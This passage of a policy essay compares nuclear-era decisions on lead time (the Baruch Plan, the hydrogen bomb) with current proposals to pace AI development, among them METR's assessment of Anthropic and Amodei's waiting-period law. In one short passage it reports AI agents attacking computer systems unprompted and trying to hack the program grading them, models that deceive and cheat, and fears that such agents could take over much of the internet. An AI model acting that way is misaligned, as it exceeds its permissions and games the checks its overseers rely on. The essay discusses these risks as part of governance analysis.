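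Rivals can often copy the leader. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had built the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. General Groves, who guarded the project's secrets fiercely, had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to mark the limit of what people could reveal. He wrongly believed the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists also obtained uranium from Germany at the end of the war, which Ord says let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year sooner.

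### A monopoly of 1,505 days

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, 1,505 days later. If all technology had developed ten times as fast, the American monopoly would have lasted about 150 days. The United Nations spent about 200 days, from 14 June 1946 to a vote at the end of December, discussing the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Even if the talks had begun on the day of the first American test, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb about 50 days before the vote.

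This assumes that diplomacy does not speed up, but some of the work could have gone faster. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a complete counterproposal five days after hearing the American one.

The comparison also leaves out the time the American government needed to decide what to propose. It presented its plan 333 days after its first test. If technology had developed ten times as fast, the Soviet Union would have tested its own bomb about six months before the Americans presented their plan. Even if technology had developed only 2.8 times as fast, the American monopoly would have ended by the time of the vote, about 530 days after the first test.

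### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, supervised the work. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could stop governments from misusing their own nuclear plants, so they wanted a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb.

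The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would start far ahead of the others. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a series of stages, and the plan set no date for it to stop making them. A history from Los Alamos National Laboratory says the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

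President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) quotes in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Baruch had changed the proposal. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over atomic matters. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States revealed anything comparable.

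Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months. The veto would remain, and each government would punish its own offenders. Only the United States had any bombs, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, considered the same problem from the Soviet side. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

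The two sides spent much of their time arguing about the veto, which mattered little. If a country broke the agreement and began building bombs, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the vote was in effect a defeat.

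### Would more time have saved the plan?

The American monopoly lasted another 973 days after the vote, almost five times as long as the talks had taken. Diplomats kept meeting for much of that time but reached no agreement, which is fairly good evidence that distrust was a bigger obstacle than the schedule.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their army in Europe was much smaller than the Soviet one, and by mid-1946 they were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Even with goodwill, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have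 shown their bombers where to find Soviet atomic plants.

Expecting a long lead may even have made agreement harder, because people who thought they would stay ahead for ten years had little reason to offer painful concessions. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, warned that another country could catch up within four years. Many officials preferred to believe Groves, who compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

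If American leaders had known they had only 150 days, they might have bargained harder for a deal or been more tempted to attack. During the real monopoly, several generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The United States was poorly prepared for an attack, since it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of its targets were.

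More time might have helped a little. American scientists were the strongest lobby for international control, but they spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Zaidi and Dafoe think the arguments over international control might have been less partisan if the two debates had happened one after the other, though they doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan.

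They think success would have required much larger changes, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. The second possibility weakens the case that a longer lead helps diplomacy. If technology had developed faster, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb sooner, and the two governments might have found it easier to make equal concessions. They agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963 and to limit some of their missiles in 1972, when both had large arsenals. But by then Stalin was dead and both governments had lived with the bomb for many years, so nobody can be sure how much equality contributed.

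### The decision to build a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 left the Americans with another choice about lead time. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atomic nuclei fuse, and its power is limited only by what an aircraft or missile can carry. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942, but in 1949 nobody knew how to make it work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
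| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet test |
| 30 October 1949 | A committee of scientists advises against developing a hydrogen bomb |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will go on |
| 9 March 1951 | Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam report the idea that makes it practical |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States carries out the first full test |
| 12 August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion |
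| 1 March 1954 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft can carry |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first true hydrogen bomb |

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb in early October 1949. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. The physicist Herbert York, who later directed a weapons laboratory, quotes the committee's report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight who attended hoped the world could avoid it.

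Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that it might become a means of genocide, and that American atomic bombs would be an adequate answer if the Soviet Union built one anyway. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a violation without inspectors, because a country that built the weapon would have to test it.

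The commissioners disagreed, so Truman sought advice from Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission; Acheson, now secretary of state; and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense. The three met as a group only twice before recommending to Truman, in a seven-minute meeting, that he go ahead. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice.

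Truman had taken 130 days since announcing the Soviet test, and no technical deadline forced him to decide in January. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books that newspapers had begun to report on the secret debate and Truman wanted to decide before the public joined in. The end of secrecy set the deadline, as it later did in the Cuban crisis. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports a March 1950 poll in which 68 per cent of Americans wanted to seek international control before going ahead, though most expected the attempt to fail. The poll suggests that a public debate might have been awkward for Truman.

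### A test ban that nobody proposed to Truman

Bundy thought Truman was right to pursue the hydrogen bomb rather than give it up unilaterally, but that his advisers should have offered him another choice. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Each could have monitored the other from outside its borders, as the Americans had done when they detected the Soviet atomic test. Scientists could have continued theoretical work, so a country that kept its promise would not have fallen far behind one that broke it.

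Fermi and Rabi had come close to this idea, but there is no record that anyone asked them to develop it. The committee had accepted strict secrecy, and its members left most of the lobbying to the other side. Bundy also thought the argument had become so bitter that Oppenheimer preferred opposing the weapon outright to seeking a compromise. None of these problems came from a shortage of time. Truman could have proposed a ban at any point in the 1,005 days between his decision and the first full test.

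In the spring of 1952 Acheson asked a panel that included Oppenheimer and Bush to study disarmament. Bundy was its secretary, so his later essay is partly a defence of a cause he had worked for. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show that on 6 May Bush suggested telling the Soviet Union that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if it made the same promise. He offered this only as an example of an agreement that needed no inspectors. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that it would undermine the argument, which the American government had made since the Baruch Plan, that inspection had to come first.

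The panel then recommended postponing the test, because an agreement would be much harder once one country knew that its bomb worked. Bush took the case to Acheson, who would not try to stop a project with so much technical success and political support behind it. No one asked Truman to wait for the sake of an agreement.

Truman considered a much shorter delay, because the test was due three days before the presidential election. Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to postpone it until after the vote but gave up when advisers said even a brief delay would be too wasteful. Bundy recalled instead that Truman thought such a delay would let politics interfere with national security. On either account, the project had enough momentum by the autumn of 1952 to make a pause of even a few days difficult.

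### How much lead was at risk

Strauss believed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb before starting its own, it might never have had time to catch up. York concluded that the Americans could have matched the Soviet programme even if they had done nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953. They would also have had far more atomic bombs in the meantime. Bundy found this convincing as a technical argument but thought that any president who had held back would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union then seemed to pull ahead.

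York's conclusion depends on whether American scientists would have found the right design during a ban, as a rough calculation shows. The Americans needed 1,005 days from Truman's decision to their first full test. If they had started in August 1953 and taken as long again, they would have tested in May 1956, about six months after the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb. But they needed only 603 days from Teller and Ulam's report to the test. If theoretical work had continued under a ban and scientists had already found the right design by August 1953, the test could have come in April 1955, more than seven months before the Soviet one. Neither test would have given them a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and the comparison assumes that the Soviet Union would have kept to its actual dates.

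If development were compressed, this kind of agreement would be riskier. At ten times the speed, the American advantage in the more favourable case would shrink from 229 days to 23. In 1949 the American government took 25 days to detect, confirm and announce the Soviet test. If detection and confirmation still took as long as in 1949, the government could lose its whole advantage before it began to respond, so faster monitoring would be as valuable as a longer lead.

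It's also unclear how much an order to hurry can speed up research. After Truman's decision, the project made little progress for over a year because calculations showed that the existing design would probably not work. Teller later said that the bomb could have come about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had encouraged scientists to work on it after the war. Hans Bethe thought the decisive idea had come from a series of accidents, and that more money and staff would not have produced it sooner. Both men were arguing over who was to blame for the delay, so it's hard to fully trust either account.

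### When the Soviet programme began

A test ban would have been more promising if the Soviet Union had not yet committed itself to the weapon. In 1982 Bundy could find little evidence of when it made that commitment, but he saw no sign that Soviet leaders had hesitated. Records released after the Cold War show that Soviet physicists were working on hydrogen bombs before Truman's decision. A group under Igor Tamm began theoretical work in 1948, and by the end of that year Andrei Sakharov, one of its members, had proposed the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

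The Soviet government ordered scientists to build a hydrogen bomb in late February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing suggests the American decision may have sped up the Soviet programme, although the scientists already had a promising design. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The case for renouncing the bomb unconditionally therefore looks weak, and neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a strong reason to expect the Soviet Union to follow the American example. A mutual test ban would have depended less on trust, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted it.

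### Leading a race and starting one

Some people who feared these weapons still wanted the United States to develop them quickly. In May 1945 Conant wrote to Bush that the government should give equal priority to all-out research on a hydrogen bomb and to an international commission on armaments. He thought there were five to ten years to do both. A responsible country with a long lead can take time over safety, offer terms to countries that have not caught up, and deter a more aggressive rival. The physicist John Wheeler joined the hydrogen bomb project after Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb.

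The American monopoly on the atomic bomb supports only part of this argument. It gave the United States time to propose terms, but the Soviet Union rejected them and built its own bomb. A lead helps diplomacy only if the leader offers terms its rival would accept, and a government that feels safely ahead may see no need to offer them.

Rushing to develop a technology can also start a race where none existed. Haydn Belfield argues this in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay on American fears of falling behind. The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German bomb programme that never became serious, and Belfield thinks it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. In November 1957 an official study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap". American intelligence soon expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961. When analysts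 got good evidence that year, they counted four, against about 40 American ones. Belfield estimates that because of the American response, large-scale building of such missiles began about five years earlier than it would have otherwise.

The Soviet Union made the same mistake in the 1970s, when it built a huge biological weapons programme partly because it assumed the United States was secretly breaking the treaty against such weapons. President Nixon had actually closed the American programme.

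A rival's progress is easier to judge in hindsight. The United States overestimated the Soviet missile force after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile first and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. Governments also underestimate rivals, as the Americans did when they expected their atomic monopoly to last into the 1950s. The race for the hydrogen bomb was real, since both countries were working on it before either leader ordered a full programme.

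Good intelligence about a rival is therefore valuable, but it takes time to collect. The Americans needed about 43 months after the Gaither Report to discover that the missile gap did not exist. If they had built missiles ten times as fast but learned about Soviet missiles at the same speed, they would have finished a five-year expansion in six months, about three years before discovering the mistake.

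## Artificial intelligence and attempts to lengthen the interval

Most inventions speed up work in one field, but artificial intelligence could do research in many fields at once, so people now ask about future compression. Some of the companies building AI have also started proposing to lengthen their own development interval, as the biologists at Asilomar did, but the companies already have customers, shareholders and rivals.

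### A century of research in a decade

The forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

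MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing at least 600 times as fast as human effort. The figure comes from dividing yearly growth of 2,400 per cent by yearly growth of 4 per cent, which exaggerates an already huge gap. AI effort doubles 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles once in almost 18 years, so the ratio of their doubling rates is about 80.

None of this matters much until AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, which they think likely within two decades. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs bigger, and AI does not set off a loop of ever faster improvement in its own software. Even so, AI effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

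More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the easy discoveries are made first. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in effort. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments. Even then, their conservative scenario has a thousand times more research effort than it needs.

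A simplified growth model shows how much duplication matters. Let the flow of new ideas be proportional to research effort raised to the power *λ*. Effort normally grows at a continuous rate *n* of 0.039 (4 per cent a year), and after parity at *n*′ = 1.61 (fivefold a year). If research is now growing steadily, the decade after parity brings *Y* years of ordinary progress, where

e^(*λnY*) = 1 + (*n*/*n*′)(e^(10*λn*′) − 1).

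The speed at which ideas get harder to find drops out of the formula, because it already affects today's rate of progress.

| *λ* | Extra ideas from doubling the effort | Growth in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress in the conservative scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | About 850-fold | About 320 years |
| 0.5 | 41% | About 25,000-fold | About 220 years |
| 0.25 | 19% | About 30-million-fold | About 90 years |

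Even with severe duplication, the forecast is still for almost a century of progress in the decade. It is much more sensitive to the assumption that AI can do nearly all of a researcher's thinking. Models do best on tasks with clear instructions and quick feedback, but researchers have to choose what to work on and often wait days for results. By Amdahl's law, any part of the work that stays at human speed would limit the overall speedup.

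The tenfold allowance for experiments is also a guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and that the overall pace is an average across fields. A century's worth of progress could come mostly from mathematics and computer science while medicine stood still. This reply defends the claim about overall pace but weakens its link with governance, since a decade of extraordinary progress in mathematics would probably force fewer hard choices on governments than the same progress in biology.

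### What METR found at Anthropic

Some evidence now supports the first step in this forecast, in which AI speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would have sped up only about 1.2-fold without AI.

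The main measurement, an index of test scores, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Staff who used the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave those guesses little weight because they were casual and measured individual output rather than the company's.

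The index may exaggerate the change because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot verify much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair concern, but it means a legislature must rely on other people's judgement of how much time it has.

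A doubling at one company is much smaller than a tenfold speed-up of all technology. In terms of the ratio *T*/*D*, it puts *k* at about 2 for one product. But it surprised people who study the question full time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Governments that plan around expert forecasts could easily have less time than they thought.

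### How fast governments have moved

The European Union's AI Act took 1,198 days to come into force, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to 1 August 2024. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had not covered. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

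Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. At one new model every month or two, a company could finish between 20 and 40 in the time the Act took to go from proposal to law. That comparison overstates the problem, because few of those models would require a new law, but a legislature that takes this long still has to write rules for models that nobody has seen.

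The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. It found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, most of them voluntary, in 2025. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

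### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo made a similar point about learning by doing. Amodei argued that by 2026 models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study. A group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that a more capable group could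 take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wants companies to use the time to fix weaknesses in how they monitor and isolate their models, work on alignment (making models reliably pursue the goals people intend), study what happens inside the models, and improve testing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the September call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

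In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (30 November 2026) outlined a law for the companies with the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and audits, independent evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and limits on capabilities that advance faster than safety. Under the speed limit, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation, but could use it for safety work in the meantime. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

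Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment.

| Proposed or current wait | Length | Question it leaves time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay before pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Are security and alignment good enough to begin? |
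| Anthropic's experimental rule for each new frontier model | 14 days | Is the model safe to use in building stronger ones? |
| Legal wait for all frontier companies | 60–90 days, or longer if an agency decides | May this model help build its successor? |
| Legal capability thresholds | Until safety has improved enough | May a company train or release a more capable model? |
| Amodei's aim for the industry | An extra year or two | How can people control stronger models, and how do they want to use them? |

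Engineers and regulators would settle most of these questions. Amodei says that society needs more time to deliberate, but only the extra year or two is long enough for much public argument, and nobody is responsible for organising it. Truman's advisers spent his 103 days preparing a plan and never asked him to choose between alternatives, and the same could happen here. The proposed law would do better on narrower questions, since an agency would have to decide at a set point whether a company could continue.

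The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This raises the question of whether some systems should exist at all, which the waiting periods do not settle.

### How much time the waits would gain

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added waiting periods to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new AI system. It is still modest because researchers keep working with the last system they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

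A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. If better models double the speed of research every six months, a company whose tools are always 60 days out of date works at

2^(−60/182) = 80 per cent

of full speed. With a 14-day lag it works at 95 per cent. Gould and Bostock's 126 days are about a third of the shorter delay Amodei hopes for, so the proposed wait would need a good deal of help from the other rules.

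The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's own delay to achieve far less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. That is plausible if most progress comes from work that does not need a new base model, or if other companies reach the dangerous capabilities first. UA.News reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and that Amodei expects this to offset part of the delay, but by no means all of it. Both could be right, because a model can arrive several weeks late while the research it contributes to falls only a few days behind.

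Some critics find the numbers absurdly small. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Even if each 14-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the six waits would add only 84 days.

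### Rivals who follow closely

Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

The size of that lead may depend on how fast the leader goes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and copy proven methods. If American companies keep new models to themselves for longer, the Chinese companies have less to copy.

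Holding back releases could therefore protect the lead, or even lengthen it. Slowing the research itself would shorten the lead, though ChinaTalk does not expect the lead to disappear. Even if China did not slow down at all, a six-month lead would outlast a delay of 126 days but not one of two years. Companies that depend on each new American model are easier to slow down than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet Union also copied the American bomb, but it could go on learning from the published Smyth Report however slowly the Americans worked afterwards.

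### The cost of waiting

If advanced AI would cure most diseases, people will die during any delay who might otherwise have lived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only people alive today and leaves out future generations. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. They would then gain expected years of life unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded

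1 − 40/1,400 = 97 per cent.

This does not mean that they should hurry, because waiting may make success more likely. More than 60 million people die each year, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If *q* is the chance of catastrophe, a further year of waiting pays, on this narrow accounting, roughly when safety research reduces *q* by more than

0.75% × (1 − *q*).

When the risk, *q*, is 20 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. Cutting it to 15 per cent would easily justify the wait, but cutting it to 19.5 per cent would not. Anyone who also counts the interests of future generations should be willing to wait longer for a much smaller reduction.

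Bostrom finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This resembles Amodei's argument that a delay is most useful once powerful models exist to study. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

More safety research need not slow progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. At full speed, progress from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best experts takes 18 months. In one scenario, the chance of losing control of AI during this period is 75 per cent. The risk falls to 51 per cent if customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the period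 and the company uses the freed computing power for safety research. Also allowing a regulator to slow capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

In this example, almost all of the risk reduction that people usually credit to extra time comes from extra effort on safety. But the result depends on how the company divides its computing power. Gan cites one leading company's accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of spending on computing goes to things other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking computing power from capability research becomes the cheaper way to reduce risk, even though it causes delay. The risk figures are assumptions. In a second scenario, which starts with a 25 per cent risk, the safety work cuts the risk to 14 per cent.

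### AI that helps people decide

AI could also help the people who govern it work faster, raising *h* along with *k*. If Anthropic's twofold acceleration were the only problem, officials who decided twice as fast would have as many rounds of deliberation per step as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to check arguments, make forecasts and predict the effects of policies. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted about two months.

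AI negotiators might do things that people cannot. Two governments could give secret information to AI systems that work out an agreement, report only its terms and delete the rest. That might have eased the dispute over inspections under the Baruch Plan. But the governments would first have to trust the systems, and in 1946 the two sides did not trust each other's inspectors.

Officials often cannot use or trust the best AI tools. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Politicians also tend to pick advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, so they may prefer an AI that flatters them. Good advice can also arrive too late, since someone might use a moderately capable AI to seize control of a government before anyone has built a wiser one to prevent it.

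Leaving decisions to AI altogether would remove the human bottleneck, but people would no longer be governing the technology. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a dispute over whether AI companies are planning for this. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, denies that researchers quietly agree on such a handover. Mowshowitz thinks most companies know people do not want one but have no better plan. If a government stays in charge and half of its deciding has to happen at human speed, it can decide at most twice as fast as before (*h* = 2). That would be enough for the acceleration METR measured but far too little for a century of progress in a decade.

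### Regulatory capture and invisible pauses

Companies that ask for regulation may want rules that their competitors will struggle to meet. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Callander and Dickinson both give reasons to take the charge seriously. But the plan would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws and leave AI companies liable for harm they cause carelessly, which is hard to explain as pure self-interest. Still, a company that already hosts outside evaluators would lose little if every rival had to host them too.

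Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check whether its delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month on 26 October, before it went public, so the November announcement was only partly new. Tech Trenches still believes that the schedule changed in some way, because false statements in a share prospectus carry legal risks.

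Legal requirements may not solve this problem if companies can satisfy them on paper. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts that its tests and audits would have much effect. He says companies have so far given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A 14-day rule is especially hard to police because the company decides which research counts as safety work.

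Anthropic's investors also create momentum like that around the Manhattan Project. The company raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and it warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A six-week delay in one training run is more than Truman achieved in 1952, when he could not postpone a hydrogen bomb test by a few days. But Anthropic kept releasing products, and an order to delay those would be much harder to carry out.

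### Decisions made in advance

Companies can make some decisions before the technology arrives. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He recommends that companies publish rough if-then commitments now and revise them often. For example, a company might commit that if a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, it will not release the model without particular safeguards. The company can then argue about the safeguards before it has a finished product to sell.

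Governments could do the same with warning signs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, people may treat each small advance as normal and never decide the emergency has begun. A trigger could recall a legislature or give an agency temporary powers, as the 2004 law did for the FDA before Covid-19. It doesn't have to specify everything that follows.

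Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share of the power and wealth from advanced AI over a 20 per cent chance of getting all of it. Once one country has clearly won, it has little reason to share. AI researchers also have limited time to act, because refusing to work for reckless companies gives them leverage only while those companies need them. Faster AI development brings both deadlines closer, so these agreements cannot wait for better AI advice.

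Preparation has limits, since nobody in 1925 could have drafted sensible rules for the internet. Commitments made in advance can also be weakened when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI research, and on 10 November 2026 the company said it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected. Because of the threshold, Anthropic had to answer a question it might otherwise have put off. But Anthropic had written the threshold, judged when it applied, and could still change the consequences of meeting it.
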